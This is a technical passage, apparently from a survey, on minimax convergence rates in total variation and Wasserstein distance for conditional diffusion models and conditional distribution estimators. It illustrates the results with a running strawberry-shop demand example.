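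Convergence may be unavoidably slower without a lower bound on the density. Oko and colleagues point out that minimax rates are sometimes worse when the density can approach zero. Zhu reports that Zhang and colleagues removed the lower bound in 2024 for models without covariates. Conditional results have lagged behind. Tang and colleagues assume bounded outcomes and a density bounded below for their TV rates, and Zhu keeps the Gaussian factor. *Deep Bootstrap* (2026) removes a different restriction, the extra smoothness near the boundary that Oko and colleagues needed, and keeps the minimax rate for its class of densities.

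### Whether the faster rate is the best possible

Fu and colleagues describe their rate as matching the minimax lower bound, but they prove that lower bound only for the case without covariates. For densities of the Gaussian-factor form, no estimator based on n draws has a worst-case expected TV error that shrinks faster than n^(−β/(dY+2β)). Setting dX = 0 in their upper bound gives the same exponent.

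Later work closed most of the gap. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* (2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds for the expected TV error of conditional distributions, with separate smoothness indices for outcome and covariate. When both indices equal β, the exponent is β/(dX+dY+2β), the same as in Fu and colleagues' theorem, although the class of distributions is somewhat different. The lower bound in *Deep Bootstrap* assumes that the covariate's density stays above a positive constant on its cube, a condition the upper bound does not need.

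### Guidance and steering

Fu and colleagues analyse models trained by classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2022. One network learns the score with and without the covariate, so the training loss averages two errors, and the conditional error is at most twice that average. Hiding the covariate in training therefore increases the bound by only a constant factor.

In practice, the main use of the second score comes at sampling time. A user picks a guidance strength w and replaces the conditional score with

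(1 + w) · (score given x) − w · (score without x).

This exaggerates whatever distinguishes x from the average, and image generators use it to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. The theorem's sampler uses only the conditional score, so w = 0.

A positive w generally changes the distribution that the sampler targets, even if both scores are exact. In the strawberry shop example, the score at one noised point was 0.29 over all days, when the coach stops half the time, and 1.09 on fine days, when it stops 90% of the time. With w = 1 the guided score is about 1.9, whereas certainty that the coach will stop would give only 1.22. In this example the guided score exceeds the fine-day score at every point and every noise level, so the sampler produces coach-party demand on more than 90% of fine days. A seller who used these scenarios would overestimate the chance of a busy day, and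 more training data would not correct the error.

Some users want to restrict a pretrained model to a chosen set of outcomes S. For example, a chain of shops may want scenarios in which total demand exceeds its warehouse capacity. It could generate scenarios and discard those that don't qualify, but if the event has probability 0.1%, this takes 1,000 runs on average for each scenario kept. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, change the sampling process instead. Let h(t, y) be the probability that a run at y at time t will end in S. Adding the gradient of log h, scaled by the noise level, to the sampler's drift makes every run end in S, and the outcomes follow exactly the pretrained model's distribution restricted to S. This is Doob's h-transform, a classical construction. Since h is unknown, they estimate it by regression on runs of the pretrained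 model, which needs no new data and leaves the original network unchanged.

The TV bound combines the error of the pretrained model with the error of the estimated guidance. It assumes that S has probability at least ρ under the true distribution. The bound depends on ρ because conditioning two distributions on such an event can multiply their TV distance by up to 1/ρ. A model with a TV error of 0.005 may have an error as large as 0.5 after conditioning on an event of probability 1%.

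One version of the bound also assumes that the error in the gradient of log h stays below a constant everywhere. This is a strong assumption, because outside S the gradient grows without limit as the run nears its end. The theorem takes the score error and the guidance error as given, so it gives no rate in n. Guo and colleagues also prove a W2 bound under further stability conditions.

### Applications at a single covariate value

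Fu and colleagues apply their theorem to three problems in which the user cares about one covariate value x*, while the theorem controls only the average. They bridge this gap with a distribution shift coefficient, which is the square root of the largest ratio, over all networks in the class, of the squared score error at x* to the average squared score error. If "storm" is a separate category and 1% of days are storm days, that probability limits the coefficient to at most √100 = 10 on those days. Any single value of a continuous covariate has probability zero, so this argument gives no limit. The coefficient is a factor in each of the three bounds below, so the bounds are informative only where it is finite and does not grow too quickly with n.

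In reinforcement learning, an agent that plans ahead needs the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. If states have dimension dS and actions have dimension dA, the outcome has dimension dS and the covariate has dimension dS + dA, so the TV error is of order n^(−β/(2dS+dA+2β)). With six state coordinates, two action coordinates and β = 2, halving the error takes 512 times as much data. The result assumes that the transition density has the Gaussian factor, that the training triples are independent, and that the state–action distribution has light tails rather than bounded support.

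**Generating outcomes with a high reward.** The covariate is a noisy reading of a reward r(Y), and the user asks the model for samples whose reading equals a. If r lies between −L and L and the Gaussian-factor assumption holds, Fu and colleagues show that the expected shortfall of the samples' reward relative to a is at most of order L·n^(−β/(dY+1+2β)), where the 1 in the exponent is the covariate's dimension.

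A TV guarantee can control only the gap between the learned and true conditional distributions, and the true distribution's average reward may fall short of the target a. Suppose rewards are close to +1 or −1 with equal odds and are measured with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Outcomes with a measured reward of 1 then have an average true reward of about 0.76, so even a perfect model conditioned on 1 falls short by 0.24. The stated bound on the whole shortfall therefore requires that outcomes with a measured reward of a have an average true reward of at least a.

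In a linear inverse problem, the task is to recover Y from a lower-dimensional measurement X = HY + noise, as when reconstructing an image from a few blurred readings. The TV error is of order n^(−β/(dY+2β)), and the estimated mean of Y given X converges at the same rate. The dimension of X does not appear in the rate because the link between X and Y is linear with Gaussian noise, so the only rough function to learn is the density of Y, which must have the Gaussian-factor form. The theorem also requires the eigenvalues of HHᵀ to lie between σ² and a constant times σ⁴, where σ² is the noise variance. Both bounds can hold only if σ² is not too small, which rules out nearly exact measurements.

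### A stronger divergence and fewer covariate dimensions

Tian and Shen (2026) keep the Gaussian-factor assumption in *Enhancing Accuracy in Generative Models via Knowledge Transfer*. For smoothness above 1, they bound the expected square root of the KL divergence at the same rate that Fu and colleagues have for TV. Their result is stronger because a bound on KL implies a bound on TV, but not the reverse.

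Their sampler also runs to time zero. Over the final interval, where no score was trained, it reuses the score fitted at the early stopping time. The true score changes little over that interval when the density is smooth enough. For smoothness β ≤ 1, they stop early instead and claim only the TV bound. Zhu later obtained a KL bound for every β > 0, with finitely many sampling steps.

They also treat the case where the distribution of Y depends on X only through a shorter summary of dimension dH, as a picture may depend on the meaning of a prompt but not on its exact wording. The exponent in the bound becomes β/(dH+dY+2β), and the bound gains an error term for learning the summary. With twenty covariates, one outcome and β = 2, halving the original bound takes about 5,800 times as much data, compared with about 11 times as much when a two-dimensional summary is known.

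A developer can train the summary on a larger dataset for a related source task, freeze it, and fit only the remaining network on the target data. Tian and Shen assume the two tasks share the same summary, and that a summary's error on the target task is at most a constant times its error on the source task. If the tasks are only weakly related, pretraining can make the model worse, as their numerical experiments also show.

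## The conditional guarantee in Wasserstein distance

A demand forecast that is half a kilogram too high can have the largest possible total variation (TV) error, and the data needed to reduce TV error grow steeply with the dimension of the outcome. Tang and colleagues also bound the error of a conditional diffusion model in W1, the distance used in the excess-risk inequality. Their W1 rate is faster than their TV rate, and a version of it also holds for outcomes that lie on a curved surface and have no density.

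### The theorem for outcomes with a density

The covariate lies in the cube [−1, 1]^dX and the outcome in the cube [−1, 1]^dY. The conditional density p(y|x) has smoothness index αY in the outcome and αX in the covariate, and for every x it stays above a positive constant throughout the outcome cube. As in Fu and colleagues' theorem, training finds the exact minimizer of the score matching loss over a class of ReLU networks. Sampling runs in continuous time down to the early stopping time t0.

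With probability at least 1 − 1/n over the training sample, the covariate-averaged errors are then at most of the following order, up to logarithmic factors:

- TV: n^(−1/(2 + dX/αX + dY/αY));
- W1: the larger of n^(−1/(2 + dX/αX)) and n^(−(1 + 1/αY)/(2 + dX/αX + dY/αY)).

If both indices equal β, the TV rate is the same as Fu and colleagues' faster rate. Separate indices also cover cases where the two differ. For example, the distribution of demand may have sharp local features, which makes αY small, but change very gradually with temperature, which makes αX large.

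The lower bound on the density means that every outcome in the cube is possible for every value of the covariate. Like the Gaussian factor, this assumption rules out the strawberry shop. In *Neural Network-Based Diffusion Models Adapt to Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Data Structure*, Wu and Cai argue that conditions such as uniformly bounded densities often fail for high-dimensional data, and prove an adaptation result for distributions with several peaks.

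### The covariate term and the detail term

The first part of the W1 bound, the covariate term n^(−1/(2 + dX/αX)), is the classical rate for predicting a mean from dX covariates. It measures how hard it is to learn how the outcome depends on the covariate, and the outcome's dimension and smoothness do not affect it. The other part, the detail term, measures how hard it is to recover the fine shape of each conditional distribution. It depends on the dimension and smoothness of both the covariate and the outcome.

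The larger of the two sets the rate. To compare them, write q = 2 + dX/αX. The detail term is the larger one when

(1 + 1/αY)/(q + dY/αY) < 1/q,

which simplifies to dY > q. The smoothness αY cancels, so the switch happens at

dY = 2 + dX/αX

however smooth or rough the density is in the outcome.

Since q is greater than 2 whenever there are covariates, the covariate term sets the rate when there are one or two outcomes. A shop that forecasts a single quantity can therefore learn its whole distribution in W1 at the classical rate for learning its mean, if the density meets the conditions above.

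With five covariates, ten outcomes and both smoothness indices equal to 1, q is 7 and the detail term is larger. The W1 error shrinks like n^(−2/17) and the TV error like n^(−1/17). Halving the W1 error therefore takes 2^8.5 ≈ 360 times as much data, and halving the TV error takes 2^17 ≈ 130,000 times as much. A firm with 10,000 records would need 3.6 million to halve the W1 error and 1.3 billion to halve the TV error. The table gives these multiples for other cases, with the single shop and the chain of forty shops in the last two rows.

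| dX | dY | αX | αY | To halve W1 | To halve TV | Larger W1 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 360 | 130,000 | detail |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 256 | 4,096 | detail |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 152 | 23,000 | detail |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 1,024 | covariate |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 11 | covariate |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 41,000 | 8.4 million | detail |

When the detail term sets the rate, the W1 exponent is 1 + 1/αY times the TV exponent, so the gain is greatest for rough densities and vanishes as αY grows. On the cube, W1 ≤ D · TV also gives a W1 bound, but only at the slower TV rate. In the first row, halving the 2L · W1 bound on excess risk takes 360 times as much data, while halving the bound obtained through TV would take 130,000 times as much.

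### Why late errors cost little in W1

The strawberry shop violates the density condition, but it shows the mechanism clearly. On the scale where 20 kg is −1 and 100 kg is +1, the noise at t = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.8, or 32 kg, and a sampling run can still end at either value. An error in the score at this stage changes the probability of a coach-party day, which means moving probability by 80 kg. At t = 0.0001 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 kg and the run has settled next to one of the two values, so an error shifts the result by a fraction of a kilogram.

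Errors like Model A's wrong odds arise at large noise, and errors like Model B's half-kilogram offset arise at small noise.

Oko and colleagues turned this idea into a proof for the case without covariates. They divide the noise times into windows, each ending at no more than about twice its starting time, and consider a chain of samplers. As the noise falls, each sampler switches from the true score to the fitted score at a different window boundary. Neighbours in the chain differ in a single window, and by the triangle inequality the total W1 error is at most the sum of the W1 distances between neighbours.

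Let E be the squared score error, integrated over the window that separates two neighbours. By Girsanov's theorem, the two distributions of paths are within TV distance of order √E, so we can pair the runs in such a way that they coincide except with a probability of that order. Where two runs do separate, they separate at noise time t and have little room left to move. The remaining random steps add up to about √t. The fitted score cannot push the run much further, because the network class caps its size at about 1/√t, and the integral of 1/√s from 0 to t is 2√t. Multiplying the probability by the distance gives, up to logarithms,

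contribution of a window to W1: √(t · E), contribution to TV: √E.

This is the inequality W1 ≤ D · TV with √t in place of the diameter D. For t above 1, the factor stays at 1 because the outcomes are bounded. Tang and colleagues use the same two bounds with covariates, averaged over X. Early stopping adds √t0 to the W1 error, and they choose t0 to make this equal to the detail term.

### Networks that shrink as the noise grows

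The factor √t helps only at small noise. At large noise it is close to 1, so the score error itself must be small, and a network large enough for the small-noise windows has too many weights to reach that accuracy. Oko and colleagues therefore train a separate network for each window, with smaller networks at larger noise. Tang and colleagues build the same structure into their network class.

Smaller networks suffice at large noise because noise smooths the density. At noise time t, the density has no detail finer than about √t in the outcome, so a network can cover the outcome cube with about t^(−dY/2) cells of side √t and use a polynomial in each. Training never adds noise to the covariate X, so the density's dependence on X is not smoothed. Covering the covariate cube with cells of side ε takes ε^(−dX) cells, and using a polynomial in each leaves a squared error of order ε^(2αX).

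The network then has about t^(−dY/2) · ε^(−dX) weights, and the error from fitting them to n pairs is that number divided by n. Setting this equal to the approximation error ε^(2αX) and solving for ε gives

E ≈ n^(−2/q) · t^(−dY/q).

The error and the network size both grow as t falls to t* = n^(−2/(αY·q + dY)). Below t*, both stay level because the smoothness of the clean density makes finer cells unnecessary.

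The phase transition now has a simple explanation. The squared contribution to W1 is

t · E ≈ n^(−2/q) · t^(1 − dY/q).

If dY < q, the power of t is positive, so the noisiest windows contribute most. The square root of the contribution at t = 1 is n^(−1/q), the covariate term. If dY > q, the power is negative, so the largest contribution comes from t = t*, and its square root is the detail term. The contribution to TV has no factor t, so it is always largest at t* and below.

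The next table works this out for the example with five covariates and ten outcomes, using a million pairs. It sets all constants and logarithms to 1, so only comparisons between its entries are meaningful.

| Noise time t | Weights in the network | Contribution to TV | Contribution to W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 52,000 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 (about t*) | 192,000 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
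| 0.04 (about t0) | 197,000 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

If a single network with 197,000 weights were used for every window, this calculation would give an error of 0.44 at t = 1 as well, and the W1 bound would be no better than the TV bound.

Practitioners usually train one network for all noise levels, which the W1 theorem does not cover. Oko and colleagues suggest, without proof, two reasons the result may still be relevant. Training may favour simple solutions at large noise without any explicit limit on size, and some practitioners already give more weight to large noise in the loss.

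### Outcomes on a curved surface

High-dimensional outcomes often have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. A picture with a million pixels may vary in only a few dozen ways for a given prompt. Here DX and DY are the ambient dimensions, the numbers of recorded coordinates, and dX and dY now denote the intrinsic dimensions, the numbers of degrees of freedom. Tang and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the W1 bound has the same form as before, with the intrinsic dimensions in the exponents.

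Suppose the data have 50 covariates and 1,000 outcomes, with intrinsic dimensions of 5 and 10, and both smoothness indices equal 1. Halving the W1 bound then takes 360 times as much data. With the ambient dimensions in the same formula, it would take about 10^158 times as much.

The model adapts to the surface without being given any information about it, because the noised outcomes at noise time t stay within about √t of it. The network therefore has to be accurate only in a thin layer around the surface. Covering that layer takes about t^(−dY/2) cells, however many coordinates the data have. Points farther away are so rare that the errors there are negligible.

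**Conditions.** The covariates need only have intrinsic dimension dX in a counting sense: the number of well-separated points that fit in a small ball must not grow faster than it would in dX dimensions. They need not lie on a smooth surface at all. The conditions on the outcomes are stricter. For each x, the outcomes lie on a smooth closed surface of dimension dY, without edges, and the density on that surface stays above a positive constant. The surface may differ from one covariate value to the next, but it must change smoothly. Around each point, a decoder, which is a function from dY local coordinates to the full outcome, has smoothness βY in those coordinates and βX in the covariate, with

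βY ≥ max(αY, 1) + 1 and βX ≥ αX + αX/αY.

If αX and αY are both 1, the surface's smoothness indices must both be at least 2, so the surface must be smoother than the density on it.

This is because the score at small noise pulls a noised outcome back towards the surface with a strength equal to its distance from the surface divided by about t. If the network misplaces the surface by δ, the score is off by about δ/t. The squared error integrated over a window of length t is then δ²/t, which contributes √(t · δ²/t) = δ to W1. This contribution is the same at every small noise level, and the two conditions on βY and βX keep δ below the detail term.

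The contribution to TV is δ/√t, which grows as the noise vanishes. A better analysis would not fix this, because the TV distance between distributions on different surfaces is always 1. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier result that no estimator can be consistent in TV on unknown surfaces, even without covariates.

The ambient dimensions still appear in the constants and in the powers of log n that the theorem's notation omits. In the proof, the network size contains a factor of order (log n)^DX, and the W1 bound contains the square root of this factor. With 20 recorded covariates and 10,000 pairs, the factor is about 10^19. Tang and colleagues note that the power falls to dX if the covariates also lie on a smooth surface. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks as n grows, but gives very little information about its size at 10,000 pairs.

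Earlier analyses, including one by Oko and colleagues, treated data on a flat subspace without covariates. In that setting the diffusion splits into a part along the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, which can be analysed separately. On a curved surface the diffusion does not split this way, so the error in locating the surface and the error in the distribution on it must be analysed together.

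### The simulation

Tang and colleagues test the model on synthetic data with three outcome coordinates. They draw x uniformly from [0, 1] and an angle φ uniformly from [0, 2π], and set

Y = ((1 + 1.5·cos x)·cos φ, (1 + 1.5·sin x)·sin φ, 1.5·sin x).

For a fixed x, the outcomes form an ellipse. At x = 0 it lies flat at height 0, with half-widths 2.5 and 1, and at x = 1 it is at height 1.26, with half-widths 1.81 and 2.26. In a second task, the covariate is φ and the outcomes form an arc. Because the arc has two ends, this task does not meet the theorem's requirement of a surface without edges.

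With 30,000 pairs, they compare a single ReLU network for all noise levels with five smaller networks for five ranges of noise. The single network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The five networks shrink from two hidden layers of 64 units, for noise times between 0.001 and 0.1, to two of 16 units, for times between 1 and 2. Each design has roughly nine to ten thousand weights in total.

They measure the error by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions. The five networks have a smaller error than the single network at every covariate value compared. Averaged over x, the error is 0.0021 for the five networks and 0.0031 for the single network. Averaged over φ, it is 0.0008 for the five networks and 0.0015 for the single network.

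The comparison supports the advice to shrink the network as the noise grows, but it covers only one small problem and does not measure how much the results vary between training runs. It does not test the rates, which would take several sample sizes, or the adaptation to intrinsic dimension, which would take several ambient dimensions. The discrepancy also differs from W1. Its test functions vary over distances of about 1.7, comparable to the size of the ellipses, so it is not very sensitive to fine detail.

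### What "minimax-optimal" covers

The paper's title calls conditional diffusion models minimax-optimal and manifold-adaptive, but the proofs do not establish both properties together for conditional distributions.

With covariates, the optimality claim concerns TV, for outcomes with a density and αX at most 1. It relies on Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2022), who showed that a kernel estimator, which averages over nearby observations, attains the same TV rate as the diffusion model and that no method can improve on this rate. For αX above 1 the upper bound still holds, but Tang and colleagues give no lower bound. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* later provided one.

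Tang and colleagues claim optimality in W1 only without covariates. Setting dX = 0 turns the detail term into n^(−(αY + 1)/(2αY + dY)), which is the known minimax rate in W1 when dY is above 2, both for densities on a cube and for distributions on sufficiently smooth surfaces. On the cube, Oko and colleagues had obtained a rate whose exponent falls short of this one by an arbitrarily small amount. Tang and colleagues' bound has the full exponent, with additional logarithmic factors.

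They also compare their results with ordinary regression. As αY grows without limit, the TV rate approaches n^(−1/(2 + dX/αX)), the classical rate for estimating a mean. They illustrate this with an outcome that is normal around a smooth regression function, but a normal outcome is unbounded and so violates the theorem's assumptions. The matching exponents make the formula plausible in that limit, but they don't prove a guarantee for regression with normal errors.

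The paper contains no lower bound for W1 with covariates, either on the cube or on a curved surface, so it leaves open whether another method could achieve a faster rate.

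## The limit on conditional Wasserstein error for any method

Park and colleagues prove a lower bound on W1 error that holds for every method over a very broad class of conditional distributions, and they construct an estimator that attains it. A bound of this kind would show how far any method could improve on the W1 rate of conditional diffusion models.

Their covariates and outcomes lie in unit cubes. Their main assumption, the W1 smoothness condition, is that P(·|x) changes by at most order h^β in W1 distance when the covariate moves a distance h. In the unrestricted version, each P(·|x) can be any distribution. In the smooth version, it also has a density with smoothness index τ in the outcome, and the density may be zero in places. Setting τ = 0 in the formulas below gives the unrestricted version.

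The strawberry shop fits the unrestricted version. Demand is either 20 or 100 kg, so the W1 distance between two days' demand distributions is 80 kg times the difference in the probability that the coach party comes. The condition holds if that probability changes gradually with the weather and the price.

### Estimators and generators share one limit

A conditional generator takes x and random noise and returns an outcome. Its outcomes at each x follow some distribution, so every generator is also a conditional distribution estimator. Every estimator P̂(·|x) can also be turned into a generator. When the outcome is a single number, applying the quantile function of P̂(·|x) to a uniform random number gives a draw from P̂(·|x), and a similar function exists for outcomes of any dimension. The W1 error depends only on the distribution of the outcomes, so the lowest achievable worst-case error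 is the same for estimators and generators.

The limit therefore applies to every diffusion model, no matter how large its network is or how well it is trained. The equivalence does not imply that a network of practical size can represent the required function, or that training would find it. Park and colleagues leave open whether an efficiently computed generator can attain the limit.

### How many draws one distribution takes

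Suppose first that there is no covariate, only m independent draws from a single distribution. The simplest estimate puts probability 1/m on each draw. To see its error at length scale s, divide the outcome cube into s^(−dY) cells of side s. Each cell's share of the draws is off by about √(s^dY/m), which adds up to √(s^(−dY)/m) over all cells. Correcting this means moving that much probability a distance of about s, so scale s contributes

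s^(1 − dY/2) / √m.

With one outcome, the coarse scales contribute most and the error is of order m^(−1/2). With two outcomes, all of the roughly log m scales contribute equally and the squares of their contributions add, so the error is of order √(log m / m). With more than two, the finest scales dominate and the error is of order m^(−1/dY).

Smoothness in the outcome improves the rate only in the last case. An estimator can then ignore detail finer than s, which adds an error of order s^(τ+1) because the ignored variations have height s^τ and removing them moves probability a distance s. Setting this error equal to the contribution of scale s gives an error of order m^(−(τ+1)/(2τ+dY)).

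Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019) obtained these powers of m in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* for densities bounded below by a positive constant, but left a logarithmic gap between their upper and lower bounds in two dimensions. Park and colleagues close this gap with hard examples that perturb the density at about log m scales at once.

Niles-Weed and Berthet also found that W2 error can shrink more slowly than W1 error when the density can vanish. With one outcome variable, no method can guarantee a W2 error below order m^(−1/4) in that case. For example, if demand has two separate peaks, the estimated probability of each peak is off by about m^(−1/2), and moving that much probability across the gap gives a W2 distance of order m^(−1/4). Park and colleagues extend their conditional rate to W2, but only for densities between two positive constants.

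### The rate with covariates

We can divide the covariate cube into cells of side h and treat all outcomes in a cell as draws from one distribution. Pooling distributions that differ causes a bias of order h^β. Each cell holds about n·h^dX pairs, so there is also the error of estimating one distribution from that many draws. The best h makes the two errors equal.

To bring both down to ε, the cells must have side ε^(1/β), so there are ε^(−dX/β) of them. Inverting the rates above, each cell needs about ε^−(2 + (dY−2)+/(τ+1)) draws, where (dY−2)+ means dY − 2, or zero if that is negative. Multiplying the number of cells by the draws per cell gives the total sample size, and solving for ε gives

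ε = n^(−r), with r = 1 / (2 + dX/β + (dY−2)+/(τ+1)).

For dY = 2, log n / n replaces 1/n.

With five covariates, ten outcome variables and β = τ = 1, r is 1/(2 + 5 + 4) = 1/11. Halving the error takes 32 times as many cells and 64 times as many draws per cell, or 2,048 times as much data.

| dX | dY | β | τ | r | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | any | 1/4 | 16 times |
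| 2 | 2 | 1 | any | 1/4 | slightly more than 16 times |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/11 | 2,048 times |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/15 | 32,768 times |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 3/50 | 104,000 times |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1/42 | 4.4 × 10¹² times |

A large τ almost removes the effect of the outcome dimension, but smoothness in the covariates cannot do the same for the covariate dimension, because β cannot usefully exceed 1. If β were greater than 1, we could move from x to x′ in k equal steps, each changing the distribution by at most order k^(−β). The total change would be at most order k^(1−β), which vanishes as k grows, so the distribution would not depend on x.

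### An estimator that attains the rate

In the unrestricted version, or with at most two outcomes, the estimator gives equal probability to each outcome observed in the cell that contains x. A cell with fewer than two pairs gets a fixed default distribution. The estimator is not a diffusion model and needs no neural network. To generate a scenario, the shop picks a random past day with similar weather and price. With 10,000 days and all constants set to 1, the best h is 0.1. This gives 100 cells of about 100 days each, and both errors are about 0.1.

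Like an overfitted diffusion model, this procedure only repeats past outcomes, but it attains the limit because it pools the outcomes of similar days.

For smooth densities with more than two outcomes, the estimator expands the density in wavelets, which are localized waves at finer and finer scales. It estimates their coefficients by averages, drops the finest scales, and replaces the result with a nearby probability distribution. Park and colleagues do not know how much computation this takes. The best h also depends on β and τ, and they leave open how to choose it when β and τ are unknown.

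### Why no method can do better

Suppose that in each of the shop's 100 cells the coach party comes with probability either 45% or 55%. In 100 days it comes about 45 or 55 times, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases, so the records are often not enough to tell which probability is correct. The two demand distributions are 8 kg apart in W1. Any method has an error of at least about 1.3 kg, averaged over the two possibilities.

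Park and colleagues fill the covariate cube with about h^(−dX) separate patches and choose an alternative independently in each. Only the n·h^dX pairs inside a patch carry information about its choice, so data from other patches do not help a method identify it. The difference between the alternatives fades out towards the edge of each patch. The W1 condition limits this difference to order h^β, which gives the same balance as before. With many outcomes, each patch contains many small ripples in the density instead of a single pair of odds.

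### Uneven covariates do not slow the average

The rate holds for every covariate distribution, including one with isolated values or long gaps. A cell with probability π holds about nπ pairs. With one outcome, the cell's error is about 1/√(nπ), so it contributes about π times this, or √(π/n), to the average. Since the square root is concave, the sum over cells is largest when all cells have the same probability. Park and colleagues prove the same for any number of outcomes.

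With 10,000 pairs, 100 equally likely cells and one outcome, each cell holds 100 pairs and the average error is 0.1. If ten cells instead share 90% of the probability and the other ninety share 10%, the common cells hold 900 pairs each and have an error of 0.033, while the rare ones hold about 11 each and have an error of 0.3. The average error falls to 0.06, even though the error in most cells has tripled.

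Some earlier work on the same problem did restrict the covariates. According to Park and colleagues, *Learning conditional distributions on continuous spaces* (2024) analyses local averages when the covariate distribution has a uniform lower bound. The paper also fits a model whose output changes at a bounded rate with x, which lets it turn a bound on the average error into a bound on the error at the worst covariate value. If the true distribution also changes at a bounded rate, a large error at one point implies large errors nearby, and a lower bound on the covariate density ensures that these nearby errors raise the average error.

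### The floor from covariates never seen

Higher powers of the error give more weight to rare, large mistakes. For the mean of W1^κ, Park and colleagues find that the limit is the larger of n^(−rκ) and 1/n.

The 1/n term comes from covariates that never occur in the data. If one kind of day has probability 1/n, the chance that it is absent from all n days is at least 1/4. In that case, the data contain no information about demand on such days. If two distributions at distance Δ are both possible, any forecast is at least Δ/2 from one of them. Averaged over the two, the mean of W1^κ is therefore at least (Δ/2)^κ/(4n).

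For the plain average, κ = 1, this floor is too small to matter because it dominates only when κ exceeds 1/r, which is always greater than 2. The mean of W1² therefore still shrinks like n^(−2r), apart from the logarithm when dY = 2. The quadratic bound on excess risk uses this mean. If the shop's cost is strongly convex and meets the gradient condition, its average excess risk is at most of order n^(−1/2), and halving that bound takes four times the data instead of 16. To reach the limit for every power, Park and colleagues replace the fixed grid with one that adapts to the data. Half of the pairs determine the cells, which are smaller where covariates are dense, and the other half estimate the distributions. Tang and colleagues' diffusion theorem bounds only the mean of W1, so it does not give the quadratic guarantee.

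Park and colleagues tested the lower bound in simulations with one covariate and one outcome, where 1/r = 3, and measured the mean fourth power of the error. This error fell more slowly with n when one covariate value had probability 1/n than when covariates were uniform. With n = 32,768 pairs, the rare value caused about 99% of the fourth-power error, both for the adaptive estimator and for a normalizing flow, a network that transforms noise through an invertible function. Samples without the rare value accounted for 9% of the adaptive estimator's error and 36% of the flow's. Most of the rest came from samples that contained the rare value a few times, so one or two observations of a covariate value are little better than none.

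### Why the diffusion rate can be faster

For five covariates, ten outcomes and smoothness 1 throughout, the diffusion model's error shrinks like n^(−2/17), which is faster than the limit n^(−1/11). The two results are compatible because they assume different classes of distributions. Tang and colleagues require the density to change gradually with x, whereas Park and colleagues require only that the distribution change gradually in W1, which is barely sensitive to fine detail.

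When τ = 1, a ripple of wavelength s in the outcome density can have a height of about s. Removing it requires moving a probability of about s over a distance of about s, so its W1 size is about s². The ripple can appear and vanish within a covariate distance of s² under Park and colleagues' condition with β = 1, but needs a distance of s under Tang and colleagues' condition with αX = 1. At s = 0.1 with five covariates, the first condition allows about 10¹⁰ patches of covariate space with independent ripples, and the second allows about 10⁵.

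Both rates follow from counting pairs. About n·w⁵·s¹⁰ pairs fall in a given patch of width w and outcome cell of side s. A ripple of height s is undetectable as long as s²·n·w⁵·s¹⁰ is below about 1. With w = s², ripples are undetectable up to height s = n^(−1/22), and the W1 error is s² = n^(−1/11). With w = s, they are undetectable up to s = n^(−1/17), and the error is n^(−2/17).

In general, when the detail term sets the diffusion rate, 1/r is the same as in Park and colleagues' formula, except that the covariate term dX/β is multiplied by τ/(τ+1). This factor is 1/2 in this example, and the difference vanishes for very smooth densities.

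When αX is at most 1, Tang and colleagues' densities also satisfy the W1 condition with β = αX, so their class is smaller and its limit can be lower. However, the faster diffusion rate can come with a very large constant. If each degree of warmth shifts a sharply peaked density of demand by 2 kg, the W1 condition holds with a modest constant, but the density at a fixed demand may fall from its peak to almost zero within one degree. Neither paper proves a rate for diffusion models on the larger class.

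On the smaller class, diffusion models achieve the best possible W1 rate up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* gives the matching lower bound, but its densities fall smoothly to zero at the edge of their range, while those in the diffusion theorem stay above a positive constant throughout the cube. This difference probably does not affect the rate, since the hard examples in such proofs can be ripples in the interior.

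When outcomes lie on a curved surface that varies with x, the limit has an extra term for locating the surface, n^(−1/(dY/βY + dX/βX)), where dX and dY are intrinsic dimensions. This term is smaller than the others when the surface is as smooth as Tang and colleagues require, so their W1 rate on surfaces is also the best possible.

### Limits in other distances

Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2021) proved a matching limit for TV in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness*. They first show that smoothness in the outcome alone is not enough. Suppose the covariate range is divided into very many small bins, and the density of Y in each bin is chosen at random to be either 2y or 2 − 2y, which average to the uniform density. If every observation falls in a different bin, the data look exactly as if Y were uniform and unrelated to X. The two densities are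 1/3 apart in W1, so no method can guarantee an average error below about 1/6 at any sample size.

This is compatible with a result of Dombry, Modeste and Pic (2023), in *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance*, that suitable local averages converge for every distribution. Convergence for each fixed distribution does not guarantee any particular speed, and the number of bins in the counterexample grows with n. Dombry and colleagues also give minimax W1 rates for particular classes. According to Park and colleagues, these rates cover a single outcome and place no restriction on the covariates.

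When the conditional distribution changes gradually in TV with index β ≤ 1 and the density has smoothness τ in the outcome, Li and colleagues' limit has the same exponent as the diffusion model's TV rate, with β and τ in place of αX and αY. Their estimator also bins the covariates and requires no condition on their distribution. It does not require β or τ to be known, because it uses half of the data to compute about (log n)² candidate estimates and the other half to select among them.

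*Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* connects TV and W1 through a family of distances with an index γ. Each is the largest difference in expected value over test functions with smoothness γ, so γ = 0 corresponds to TV and γ = 1 to W1. For a density with indices αX and αY, the limit is the larger of n^(−1/(2 + dX/αX)) and

n^(−(1 + γ/αY)/(2 + dX/αX + dY/αY)).

In the running example, the exponent rises from 1/17 at γ = 0 to 2/17 at γ = 1, and stays at 1/7 for γ ≥ 10/7.

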